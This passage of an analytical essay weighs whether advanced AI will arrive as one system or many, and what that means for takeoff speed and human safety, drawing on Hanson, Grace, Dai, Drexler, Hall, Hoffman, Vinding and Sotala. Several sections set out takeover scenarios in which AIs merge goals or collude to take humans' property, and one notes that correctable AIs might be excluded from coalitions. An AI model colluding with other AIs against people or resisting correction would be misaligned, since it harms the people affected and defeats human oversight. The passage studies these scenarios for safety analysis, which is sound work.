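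A weighted average doesn't always divide things as the parties would like. Suppose each unit of material makes one paperclip or one staple, and the new AI gives paperclips a weight of 0.51 and staples 0.49. It would make only paperclips. With exactly equal weights, it wouldn't care about the mixture. The staple AI would therefore want a different formula, or perhaps a lottery for the whole solar system. Neither would help people, but even AIs with very simple goals have something to bargain over.

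Hanson thought that another institution, law, could protect people. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compared planning for a future with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, but they can live well among people with unfamiliar values if those people respect their property. If robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, people could have a long and prosperous retirement.

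In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explains why powerful robots might keep to such a law. Taking one group's property makes everyone wonder who will be next. A group with many ties to the rest of society would also hear early of a plan to take its property, retaliate against those proposing it and suggest other victims. If robots gain power gradually and stay well integrated, he sees no more reason for them to exterminate humans than for people now to exterminate retirees.

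Many AIs differ from a single AI in that each can fear being robbed next. If there were 21 equally strong AIs and any majority could rob the rest, eleven could rob the other ten, then six of those eleven could rob the other five, and so on until only two were left. An AI that foresees this has a selfish reason to defend the first victims, even if it doesn't care about them. A single AI that wants both paperclips and staples has no such reason, because there is no other AI to rob it.

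The researcher Katja Grace was at first unpersuaded but partly changed her mind. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Two things that keep such a promise stable don't depend on human kindness. Anyone plotting to break it has to recruit a majority without being caught, and the recruits know that they might be the next victims. Compassion and conformity may also help, but AIs might not have them to the same degree.

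Grace also says this protection would fail if there were an obvious dividing line, such as "take from humans, but not from AIs", because every plotter would then know who was likely to join and where the robbery would stop. To blur that line, she recommends a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations, and one set of laws for everybody. The number of agents matters too, because a few agents holding half the world's power could conspire much more easily than millions could.

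Dai replied to Hanson in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). He argued that AIs that can merge their goals don't need law to keep the peace among themselves, so there may be no shared law to protect people. He also saw a problem for safety research, because an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down might be unable to merge with one that doesn't. The AIs that people could control would then be left out of the strongest coalition and might be less competitive.

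The dispute depends heavily on when AIs become able to verify one another's aims. Today's AIs have no obvious way to do this, so mergers of the kind Dai describes aren't yet practical. If AIs become only somewhat better than people at making deals before they gain most of the power, Hanson's mechanism could matter during that period. If they can verify one another's aims by then, it looks easy for them to make a deal among themselves that excludes humans.

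### Where the grouping changes the outcome

The equivalence argument compares many AIs with one AI that has the same total abilities and aims. But AIs with different aims use some of their abilities against one another. If the paperclip and staple AIs each use a tenth of their resources to guard against the other, they have less left for everything else than a merged AI would. That weakness isn't necessarily good for people, who could easily get hurt in a fight between them.

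Rivalry between AIs can also give people something to bargain with. Suppose the paperclip AI has 50 units of power, the staple AI 40 and humanity 15, and any coalition with more than half the total of 105 can decide the outcome. Any two of the three then form a majority, so humanity is formally in as good a position as either AI, despite being by far the weakest. If the AIs merged, the single AI would have 90 units, a majority without humanity.

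This answers Yudkowsky's question about threats. People can threaten the paperclip AI by offering to side with the staple AI, which they couldn't do if the paperclip AI had no rival. But the answer depends on the numbers. If humanity had only 5 units, the paperclip AI would have more than half the total by itself, and human help would be no use to the staple AI. The answer also depends on people being able to make agreements with the AIs that both sides will keep, which *AGI Ruin* denies. And if the AIs' power grows quickly while humanity's doesn't, people will soon stop being useful allies.

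The comparison also leaves out how AIs come to have their aims. Suppose each attempt to build an AI has a 10% chance of producing one that cares about people. With a single AI, people have a 10% chance of getting everything they could want and a 90% chance of getting nothing. With twenty equally strong AIs from independent attempts, there is about an 88% chance that at least one cares about people. If that AI can bargain for a twentieth of the solar system, people could live very comfortably.

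A single AI with the same mixture of aims would presumably do the same, so the two cases are strictly equivalent. But developers choose between making one attempt and making twenty, not between twenty AIs and a single AI with exactly their combined aims.

More attempts are worse if one bad AI can ruin everything. If each AI independently has a 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that all twenty are harmless is only about 12%. So it matters whether one friendly AI is enough to protect people or one hostile AI is enough to destroy them. It also matters how independent the attempts are, because AIs built by similar methods from similar data may share their faults.

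*The Polarity Problem*, a draft on whether the most powerful AIs will be one or several, concludes that several are likely to be safer for humanity. The bargaining and the repeated attempts partly support this view, but they don't show that the remaining risk is small.

### Whether many services amount to one maximiser

Drexler, who received the letter, later published *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argues in detail against treating groups of AIs as single agents. He calls the case for regarding any system of rational AI agents as one agent "extraordinarily weak". He was attacking a common inference from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

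Drexler first points out that the theorem demands very little. An agent that never acts satisfies it, as does one that values all outcomes equally or acts only once. A translation system can draw on enormous knowledge to turn one text into another without having any goal for what happens after the translation is finished. Drexler supports this point with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The thesis implies that a highly intelligent AI might have a very small goal, although writers often use it to warn that the goal might be terrible.

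Drexler then argues that even if each member of a group maximises a utility function, the group need not. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and rational agents can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. For example, two AIs might each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. A single agent that valued both AIs' scores would instead have both cooperate.

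This proves that a group of rational agents *need not* behave as one, but it doesn't prove that a particular group won't. The two AIs in the example could both gain from a binding agreement, and the writers who expect AIs to merge think that sufficiently capable AIs would find one. Drexler's best reply is that many services can't look for agreements. A fixed function that turns an input into an output can't negotiate with another function or change its behaviour to suit it. This reply is much less reassuring about a service that plans over months and keeps records of whom it has dealt with.

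He also objects that a person dealing with several AIs can choose which one to talk to and can ask one to criticize a competitor's proposal. With a single AI, there may be no one else to ask. This objection applies directly to the letter's claim that groups and individuals are equivalent from humanity's perspective, because humans would notice the difference. How useful the criticism is depends on whether the competitor answers honestly, and *AGI Ruin* assumes that the competitor would have been offered a better deal.

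Drexler concedes that developers could combine services into a system that does everything a unitary AGI would do, and that evolutionary pressures can produce powerful agents from simpler parts without anyone intending it. So he and Yudkowsky may disagree less about logic than about which AIs people will build. The paperclip and staple AIs have a great deal to offer each other because their goals could use up a solar system, while two translation systems have nothing to divide between them.

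### From aims to speed

Yudkowsky's letter is about whether AIs will value people, not how quickly they will improve. A thousand indifferent AIs could be as bad for humanity as one, even if they took a century to become powerful. Using the letter to show that grouping makes no difference to takeoff requires the further premise that many AIs would have the same total capability as one AI and would increase it at the same rate.

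That premise may be false in either direction. Fifty rival projects might waste most of their effort repeating experiments that a single project would run once. They might also try a promising method that a single project would have rejected. The equivalence argument holds total ability fixed, so it can't show which effect is larger. It casts doubt on the fourth premise of the community argument, that AIs with different aims check one another, but it doesn't settle whether one AI can get ahead of the rest or how fast they all improve.

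Takeoff speed may also help determine how many powerful AIs there are. *The Polarity Problem* starts with the idea that the first power-seeking AGI will probably end up alone if it gains power quickly compared with the lag before the second appears. The draft treats this idea as too vague to settle the question, and examines which quantities matter and how they affect the odds. But on this view, a forecast of many AIs already assumes something about takeoff speed. Rivals three months behind have time to establish themselves if the leader needs two years to become dominant, but the leader may end up alone if it needs only two weeks.

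## Whether AI is arriving as one system or many

Premise 1 of the community argument is a forecast about how people will build advanced AI, and some versions of it are old enough to check. Drexler published the most detailed version in 2019, when the best-known AI systems each did one thing, such as playing Go or translating text. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind have defended two more versions since late 2025. None of these writers treats the number of systems as a reason to expect slow progress.

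### Drexler's AI services

Drexler wanted people to think of advanced AI in terms of the tasks it performs rather than as a mind. A service, in his sense, does something a client wants within bounded time and resources.

He also distinguished developing AI from using it. A translation service doesn't need the machinery for building new AIs. Each released version can be fixed software that its developers test before release and replace later. The learning happens during development, and it can draw on the experience of many copies. A maker of self-driving cars can train its next version on millions of miles of driving a day, even if no car learns from its own trips.

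Drexler's account of self-improvement follows from this separation. Advances in AI let people automate more and more human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, so they will automate more and more of AI research. By 2018 programs were already searching for better network designs, though people had to define the range of designs to search. In a talk in London that year, Drexler recalled that a senior person at DeepMind had told him that another laborious task, choosing the settings that govern how a network trains (its hyperparameters), would require human judgment. DeepMind then published a paper in which a program outperformed people at that task.

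If this continues, AI technology improves recursively without any system rewriting itself. One service might design networks while others test them or design chips, and the whole collection gets better. Drexler disputed the assumption that AI would be a single agent, but he still expected acceleration. He called the automation of research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and thought people had grown complacent because they assumed an explosion had to wait for a self-improving agent. In his view, putting a whole research department's skills into one agent would only make research harder to automate. He expected AI development to reach a pace with "no obvious limits", although he thought people could readily control it.

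He even acknowledged that fast progress could concentrate power. If one organisation's private tools kept speeding up its research, it could get far ahead of its competitors and end up with the strongest capabilities. Takeoff in a world of AI services could therefore be both fast and local.

Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

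He gave the essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide easily. While writing it, he had to hold his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it, and he couldn't see how one service would pass such an impression to another. He also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is probably more efficient to build them once.

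Ngo also worried that the services might not stay separate. A chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution has nothing left to contribute, so the company might merge its services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats.

### General models instead of specialised ones

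Ngo's point about shared faculties has held up well. Drexler expected networks to stay specialised. He wrote that it would be surprising if one network architecture were best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French, and he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise over all of human knowledge. He pictured many services, each covering part of the space of possible tasks, with some mechanism for matching each new task to the right service.

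Developers instead built foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data that can be adapted cheaply to particular jobs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services), uses invented prices to illustrate the effect. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate each task from scratch. A hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion, and companies would work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all hundred together cost only about $1.1 trillion. Companies could then go very quickly from automating almost nothing to almost everything, without any single agent taking over.

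The essay grants that this jump may be less sudden than the example suggests, because each model is only somewhat more general than the last. Its guess is that training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) would have to grow tenfold five to ten times over to get from models that can automate a few valuable tasks to ones that can automate nearly everything. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective compute, which accounts for better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If effective compute is the right measure, the transition would take five to ten years at that pace, which is a soft takeoff unless AI speeds up the growth itself.

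Foundation models are also so expensive to train that only a few firms can afford to compete. According to the 2023 essay, a firm with a hundredth of the leader's training compute would have practically no customers. Most of the important AIs would then be built on a few base models and could inherit their faults. The essay still predicts some specialisation, because general models cost more to run. A translation service can use a small, compressed model, while an AI chief executive might need the most general model available.

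This describes the market of late 2025 fairly well. The *2025 AI Agent Index* covers thirty prominent AI agents and finds that nearly all rely on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers ran their own models. The sample favours large companies, though. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the criteria included a developer worth more than $1 billion, so the index provides little information about agents that small firms and hobbyists build from freely downloadable models.

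Some of the specialisation Drexler expected has appeared inside the models. He was struck by a 2017 translation system with a "mixture of experts", in which one part of the network sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small subnetworks chosen from thousands. The subnetworks' specialities emerged during training rather than being assigned. Genewein and colleagues report that this design has since let developers build models with trillions of parameters at a manageable cost. But all the subnetworks in such a model share a training objective and an owner, and none can move to a competitor on its own, so this division of labour does not support premises 2 or 4.

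Drexler was more accurate about the separation of development from use. Developers generally freeze a model's weights when they release it, so answering questions doesn't change the model, and improvements come with the next version. This may change, because many researchers are trying to make models learn continually while in use. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that human-level AGI requires something beyond today's methods, with continual learning among the missing ingredients. Continual learning could also make AI less like a single system, since copies that start with identical weights would diverge unless the developer kept merging what they had learned.

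### The patchwork hypothesis

A few base models can still support many agents. An agent is a model together with its scaffolding, the software that gives it instructions, tools and a way to act over many steps. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. The paper calls this a patchwork AGI.

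For example, several AI agents can work together on a financial report. An orchestrator agent divides up the work and assigns the parts. A second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The orchestrator then writes up the results. None of the four could produce the report alone, largely because each has only some of the tools. Compared with one capable agent that had all the tools, the group might finish sooner but wouldn't necessarily be able to do anything new.

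The main argument for the patchwork is economic. The best general models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates a market for specialised agents and for systems that direct work to them. Tomašev and colleagues think specialised agents could keep a slight price advantage even if the best models became much cheaper.

But a slight advantage may not be worth pursuing. Suppose a specialist costs a tenth as much to run as a general model, and a firm has a million tasks a year. If the general model costs $1 a task, specialising saves the firm $900,000 a year. If both prices fall a hundredfold, it saves only $9,000, which would hardly pay for building and maintaining the specialist. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling at least fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold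 drop would take less than three years. Specialising would still pay if the firm's use of AI grew as fast as prices fell, or if it always needed the newest and most expensive models.

The hypothesis also assumes that individual agents have large gaps in their abilities. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models couldn't complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but that limit is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Teams are useful for a job like that even if each agent has all the necessary skills, because different agents can work on different files at once.

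Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could emerge gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. If it emerged suddenly, the agents would already be running, so a single piece of software could make the whole network more capable. People might not notice straight away, because there would be no single new model to test. The speed would also depend on how easily agents can connect to one another and to businesses. Adoption could be slow if companies had to reorganise, as they did for electricity, but common communication standards could make it fast enough to outpace safety measures. The hypothesis therefore supports premise 1 but gives a new reason to doubt premise 3.

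A group of agents can also share a single set of weights. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may be copies of one base model, and count this as an advantage because it should make the agents' aims conflict less.

### The argument from earlier intelligence explosions

Evans and colleagues argue from history that AI is arriving as many systems. In their account, each earlier intelligence explosion created a new social unit of thought and did not come from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew without rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could help run a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy. Language models learn from the accumulated record of all this. If AI follows the same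 path, the next explosion will come from large societies of people and AIs. The researchers also cite the finding of conversation-like reasoning inside single models as support.

The primate example doesn't fit the pattern very well, because the hypothesis behind it is that life in larger groups favoured larger brains, which are an upgrade to the individual. The later examples fit better because nobody in Sumer could enlarge a scribe's brain or make a thousand copies of the best scribe, so people had to improve their tools and organisations instead.

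Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways in which intelligence can improve itself: changes to the design of the thinker, an accumulating stock of knowledge and tools, and the division of labour. Human genes change slowly, so most of the improvement in recent human history has come from the last two. AI developers can change a model's design quickly and precisely, so design changes may matter much more for AI than they did for people. If so, human history is weak evidence about which of the three will produce the next large improvement.

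Evans and colleagues also warn that picturing AI as a single ascending mind leads governments to try to prevent a technology that "may never exist". This is a fair objection to a policy that would work only against a single running system. But a limit on the compute used to train the largest models, or a requirement to test models before release, would apply equally whether a model runs as one copy or a billion.

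*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to the essay by the network scientist Petter Holme in March 2026, argues that if groups of AIs can be collectively intelligent, they can be collectively stupid too. Holme takes the diminishing returns to academic research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't simply keep growing with the size of the group. Perhaps humanity reached its present state of knowledge because its intelligence exceeded its stupidity, and the two now balance. AIs that learned from that knowledge would then reach the same limit. Holme says nobody knows whether this is true, and he would like people to find out before going further.

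The returns may also be diminishing because the easier discoveries came first. In mathematics, at least, AI has already gone beyond the knowledge it was trained on. The results Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. So if there is a limit, AI hasn't reached it in every field.

Holme is right, though, that the same arrangement can make a group smarter or more foolish. Suppose nine AIs vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 73% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, which is worse than any single member.

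### Teams of copies

Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is "often superficial". A developer may give copies of one general model different instructions and background material, or the copies may divide the work among themselves. The gains in efficiency often come from working in parallel. This may not remain true, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group made from a single language model can achieve more than its members could separately.

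Parallel work and specialisation affect the community argument differently. If ten copies of a model each check a tenth of a contract, they may finish ten times sooner, but any copy could check the whole contract or replace another. A human lawyer and a human engineer who build a power station together can't replace each other, so each has a reason to keep the other in business. Premise 2 relies on this kind of mutual dependence.

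In his later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that AI systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestration has become central, much as he expected. He also describes AI as a resource rather than a thing, in which case asking whether it is one or many would make little sense. He has a good case on orchestration, but in 2019 he expected the components to be diverse, and today many of them are the same few models under different instructions.

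Commenters on the 2023 essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued about whether AI was arriving as one system or many. One said that copies of ChatGPT had the same memories and more or less the same values, with no factions among them. The essay's author replied that copies of GPT-4 didn't plot or coordinate with one another, and that each was a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described. The commenter said that millions of different fine-tuned versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would look somewhat like Drexler's forecast. But the commenter saw no sign of this happening, offered to bet on it, and suggested looking again in two years.

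More than three years later, the commenter seems to have been mostly right about the models. The agent index found many products with different scaffolding on top of three model families, far from millions of distinct large models. The claim about identical memories is less accurate now. Evans and colleagues point to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that persist on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network where AI agents interact. An agent that handles one person's affairs for months builds up its own records and instructions. Two such agents can have much less in common than two ChatGPT sessions had in 2023, even if they use the same weights.

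### Where premise 1 holds

AI is already many systems if we count running instances, but the most widely used AI is a handful of model families if we count by weights. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade continued for another ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion. Developers could then, in principle, run about 10 billion times as many instances as they can today.

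Ownership of AI falls somewhere between one and many. One company may supply the model, a second build the agent and a third use it, and the AI Agent Index finds that no single company is clearly responsible for the result. Thousands of companies can therefore own agents while depending on the same few model suppliers. The agents' aims are also partly separate and partly shared, because users give them very different tasks but agents using the same weights share the dispositions instilled by training.

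Premise 1 also says that the systems interact, but most instances don't. A million copies of a chatbot can each answer a separate user without interacting with one another. Agents in a team do interact, but they usually work for one client and often under one orchestrator. A market in which agents with different owners buy and sell services would be closer to what the premise describes, but Evans and colleagues call today's platforms only "embryonic glimpses" of such a market.

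Such a market could grow quickly without making its members depend on one another. Copies of the same model can mostly do the same things, so an agent that buys work from another copy saves time but gains no new skill. So if premise 2 is true, it is probably because the few leading developers need one another or the rest of the economy, or because future AIs will differ far more than today's do.

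## Whether an AI does better to trade than to improve itself

Premise 2 of the community argument holds that no AI can get far ahead of the others, partly because each needs what the others make. Hall made the economic case for this kind of dependence in "Engineering Utopia", a 2008 conference paper whose argument he later retold for the Foresight Institute. He concluded that an AI would gain very little by working on its own improvement and would be much better off working as an accountant.

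### Hall's accountant

Hall first estimated that 30,000 people were already improving AI. About 1% of the US population were scientists or engineers, and he guessed that 1% of those worked in fields related to cognitive science. He assumed that together they were improving AI about as fast as computer hardware was improving under Moore's law. His figures imply growth of about 60% a year, compounded continuously, so AI's capability would double roughly every 14 months. Each person's share of that growth is 0.002% a year.

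An AI with the abilities of one person would therefore improve itself by about 0.002% a year if it worked on nothing else. If it took a job as an accountant and spent its salary on better hardware and software, it would benefit from the work of all 30,000 people. By the same reasoning, Hall argued that an AI with a special talent for designing chips should sell its designs to everybody and buy its software from someone else.

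On these figures, it would make sense for an AI to work alone once it was equivalent to about 30,000 people, because its own research would then match that of the whole present field. Growing at the market rate, it would reach that size in about 17 years. But Hall expected the field to grow too, because AI labour would keep getting cheaper and more of it would go into AI research. By then the field would be equivalent to 900 million people. The AI would still be doing one part in 30,000 of the work, so it would still do better to buy improvements than to make its own. Hall concluded that an AI trying to improve itself in isolation would fall steadily behind the market.

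Hall's result doesn't depend much on his estimates. He thought a real AI could put only about a tenth of its resources into improvement, since it would have to pay for power and space like any other business. But even if it could put all of them into it, and 300 researchers were enough to produce all the field's progress, it would improve by only 0.2% a year.

Hall also doubted that an AI would be unusually good at rewriting its own code. Better programming techniques soon become tools that human programmers can use, so any easy gains would already have shown up in ordinary software. The hardest part of programming is deciding what a program should do, and that takes general competence. He thought many stories of an overnight takeoff were circular, because the AI in them seemed to have superhuman abilities before it began to improve itself.

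### What the accountant needs

Hall's robustness check varies the size of the field but keeps the AI at one human equivalent. A developer with enough computers can run 30,000 copies of a human-level AI, and would reach Hall's original break-even point on the first day. (Hall also considered 30,000 copies, but as a replacement for the whole field.) The copies give their owner an advantage only until other developers have equally good AIs, because the field then grows as well and the break-even point moves away again.

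The accountant also has to earn enough to pay for its equipment. Hall noticed that an AI using a laboratory's equipment for free could spend all its time improving itself, but he set this case aside because AI laboratories had so few resources. The leading developers now have some of the largest computing budgets in the world, so this case has become the normal one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said openly that they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. These companies also sell their models' work to customers and buy hardware from suppliers, so they have chosen both of Hall's options, trade and self-improvement.

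Trade also requires suppliers willing to sell. Hall's example was that anyone is better off buying chips from Intel than trying to make them, because Intel will keep improving too. That holds as long as the buyer can get the chips, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Trade works less well for training methods, which developers often keep secret.

An AI that trades for itself also needs a legal right to its wages. No country gave AIs this right when *Engineering Utopia* appeared, and today an AI's earnings belong to whoever runs it. *AI rights for human safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. It argues that people and AIs would then gain far more from trade than from conflict. Without such rights, the developer decides whether an AI works as an accountant or helps develop its successor, and may care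 more about getting ahead of competitors than about this year's income.

Finally, the case for trade fails if one AI is much faster than the rest of the field. Hall (2007) predicted in *Self-improving AI* that ten years after human-level AI arrived, the same software on machines of the same cost would work a thousand times as fast as a person, enough to read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. That speed alone doesn't refute the case for trade, because an AI that does the work of a thousand people is still small compared with a field of 30,000, and competitors can buy the same machines.

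### Hoffman's model

An AI project can also divide its effort between trade and self-improvement. Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, worked out the best division for a simple case. The AI's capability *X* depends on its software *S*, which it has to improve itself, and its hardware *H*, which it can buy:

*X* = *S*^α × *H*^β

The exponents show how much each input matters. If α is 0.5, the AI needs four times as much software progress to double its capability. The project puts a share *A* of the AI's work into its own software and the rest into earning money for hardware. If *I* is the amount of work the AI can do, then:

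*dS/dt* = *bIA*

*dH/dt* = *cI*(1 − *A*)

Here *b* measures how good the AI is at improving its software, and *c* how much hardware it can buy with its earnings. Capability grows fastest if an extra hour of software work adds as much as an extra hour of paid work, which means that α*b*/*S* = β*c*/*H*. To keep this balance as both inputs grow, the project has to add software and hardware in the ratio α*b* to β*c*. Dividing one growth equation by the other then gives *A*/(1 − *A*) = α/β, or:

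*A* = α/(α + β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the AI should spend half its time on its own software and half working for money. If α is three times β, it should spend three quarters of its time on its own software.

Both *b* and *c* have dropped out, so if hardware becomes cheaper, the AI gets more of it but doesn't change how it divides its time. Hoffman shows that this holds even when hardware prices fall exponentially, or when the AI earns more and more for its work in a growing economy. Hall had concluded instead that improving suppliers always make it better to trade, because his AI can buy everything it needs, including better software. In Hoffman's model, trade takes up nearly all of the AI's time only if purchased inputs account for nearly all of its capability. If private software matters far more than hardware, the AI should spend nearly all its time improving itself.

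Hoffman expected that if developers shared or licensed their algorithms, anyone could put together a leading AI whenever it was profitable, and a single winner would be unlikely. If developers kept them secret, the leading project could have a substantial advantage over the next.

Even heavy dependence on suppliers doesn't keep projects close in capability. Suppose two projects buy hardware at the same fixed price, can do work in proportion to their capability (*I* = *X*), and divide their time optimally. The leader starts with a capability of 2 and the follower with 1.

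| α + β | How capability grows | Leader's capability when the follower reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | in a straight line | 11 |
| 1 | exponentially | 20 |
| 2 | to infinity in a finite time | about 1,800 |

If α and β are equal, both projects spend half their time trading in every row, yet the follower nearly catches up in the first row and falls far behind in the last. Nothing real grows to infinity, and a project that tried to buy that much hardware would drive up its price. But the table shows that an AI can depend on the rest of the economy and still leave its competitors far behind.

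Hoffman also considers a project that borrows money, which can buy hardware but not the project's private software. With equal exponents, once the project borrows as much as its AI's work is worth, the AI should spend all its time on its own software while the loan pays for the hardware. The project still depends on chip makers, but the AI has no reason to take the accountant's job. Such a project looks a lot like a well-funded AI company that spends more than it earns.

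### Ability spread over millions of people

Hall's argument is about what an AI would choose, while Magnus Vinding makes the stronger claim that an AI on its own couldn't do very much. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks this ability consists of tools. Some are in the brain, such as the processes that recognise faces. Others are hands, machines, languages and supply chains. On this view, a cleverer mind is an improvement to one tool among a very large number. His comparison of humans with chimpanzees, which Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* quotes from *Reflections on Intelligence*, rests on the same view.

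He applies this to self-improvement in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from the same book. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes Intel as a superintelligence that already improves itself. Intel's engineers use computers to design faster chips, which they then use to design the next ones. Intel has grown, but not explosively, and Vinding adds that it is a tiny part of a world economy on which it depends entirely. If a million times as many agents worked on better software, he expects that hardware production and energy would soon slow them down. He therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question about whether the economy can. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but he thinks recent trends in growth and hardware are a reason to be sceptical.

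In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Vinding also rejects the idea that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Humans have symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations, while chimpanzees have neither. He describes this as a step from zero to one, which can't be repeated. For example, AI might have better physics than ours, but it would be improving on something we already have.

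One of his examples is chess. The highest rating a human has achieved is 2882, and he cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated around 3600, about 700 points higher. A beginner is some 2,500 points below the best human, so human players cover most of the range, and the best are fairly near the top. But by Vinding's own figures, a player who is 700 points behind can expect to score about 1.5%, so the stronger player would win nearly every game. The best human also has very little to offer the perfect player in exchange for help with chess.

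An AI might not begin in the position of a person cut off from society. A commenter on Sotala's post pointed out that an AGI would have all of humanity's accumulated knowledge, and language models already come close to this. The commenter also thought that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population, because its members have to communicate and coordinate. If so, an AI could match humanity without being eight billion times as capable as a person.

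AlphaGo offers a small test of whether an AI project has to trade with specialists. Tomasik discusses Yudkowsky's argument that DeepMind built AlphaGo without buying anything from the companies that sold Go programs. It combined a widely known search method with its own new architecture, and overtook programs that others had been refining for years. Tomasik agrees that this happened but thinks it shows how simple Go is, since a program has access to the whole board and all the rules. He argues that an AI that has to find things out about the world would benefit from something like Google's search engine, and that no small project could reproduce the data and fine-tuning behind it. He expects simple AIs to keep relying on people for electricity, cooling, buildings and even security guards for a long time.

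### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Vinding responds to the point about accumulated knowledge by arguing that much of what people do in the economy isn't written down anywhere, from turning the right knobs on an oil rig to reading another person's face. People often know how to do these things but can't explain them. An AI can't work this knowledge out from first principles, so it would have to learn by long trial and error or work with the people who have it.

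In 2017 Sotala found this argument compelling, but less so than it would have been a few years earlier. Tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which was rapidly becoming one of AI's strengths. Vinding had used reading faces as an example of tacit knowledge, but computers were already better than people at recognising faces and were catching up at reading emotions. Sotala also cited Google's data centres, where DeepMind's AI improved power efficiency by 15% even though engineers had already worked hard to save electricity.

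Sotala cites a rule of thumb that a deep learning system needed at least 10 million labelled examples to match or exceed human performance. If 500 oil rigs each had one unusual fault a day for an operator to deal with, they would take about 55 years to produce that many examples. The need for data is less of an obstacle now that developers can adapt a general model to a new task with much less of it, but someone still has to record the faults.

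Sotala's other reply was that firms will do the recording because it is profitable. After the savings at Google, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said that the AI could identify where it lacked information, so Google might install more sensors. Firms can also rearrange the work so that the old know-how is no longer needed. Amazon's warehouses store goods in an order that makes little sense to people, and software directs the workers to them, so the system doesn't depend on experienced workers remembering where everything is. Sotala thought that by the time AGI arrives, there might be little essential knowledge left that only people have.

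Sotala mentioned that Uber wanted to replace its human drivers. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, but by 2025 driverless cars from Waymo, a sister company of Google, could pick up Uber customers in Austin and Atlanta. This supports Sotala, because driving is physical work that depends heavily on judgments people find hard to put into words. It also supports Hall, because Uber ended up buying from a specialist what it had tried to develop itself. Developing the cars took many years and a great deal of driving in particular cities, as Vinding might have predicted.

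AI has moved faster where the knowledge is already in a computer. The AI that translated a large codebase in under two weeks could work from the original program and test the result. But people still choose the goals of AI research, partly using judgment that nobody has fully written down. AI developers do have strong reasons to record how their researchers work.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects many organisations to change slowly. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argues that less productive sectors tend to take up a growing share of the economy. Much of American GDP already comes from inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises, and he doesn't expect them to adopt AI quickly or use it well. This is a good reason to doubt that firms everywhere will reorganise as Sotala described. It matters less for whether AIs depend on people, because an AI developer,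 which needs chips, electricity and research staff, can get far ahead even if schools and hospitals change little.

### When the trading partners are other AIs

Hall and Vinding both give an AI a reason to trade, but not necessarily with people. Sotala asks the reader to imagine being a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human. To that mind, a task that takes an hour of thought would seem to take an hour if another digital mind did it, but 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, if a human did, so most customers would choose the digital mind.

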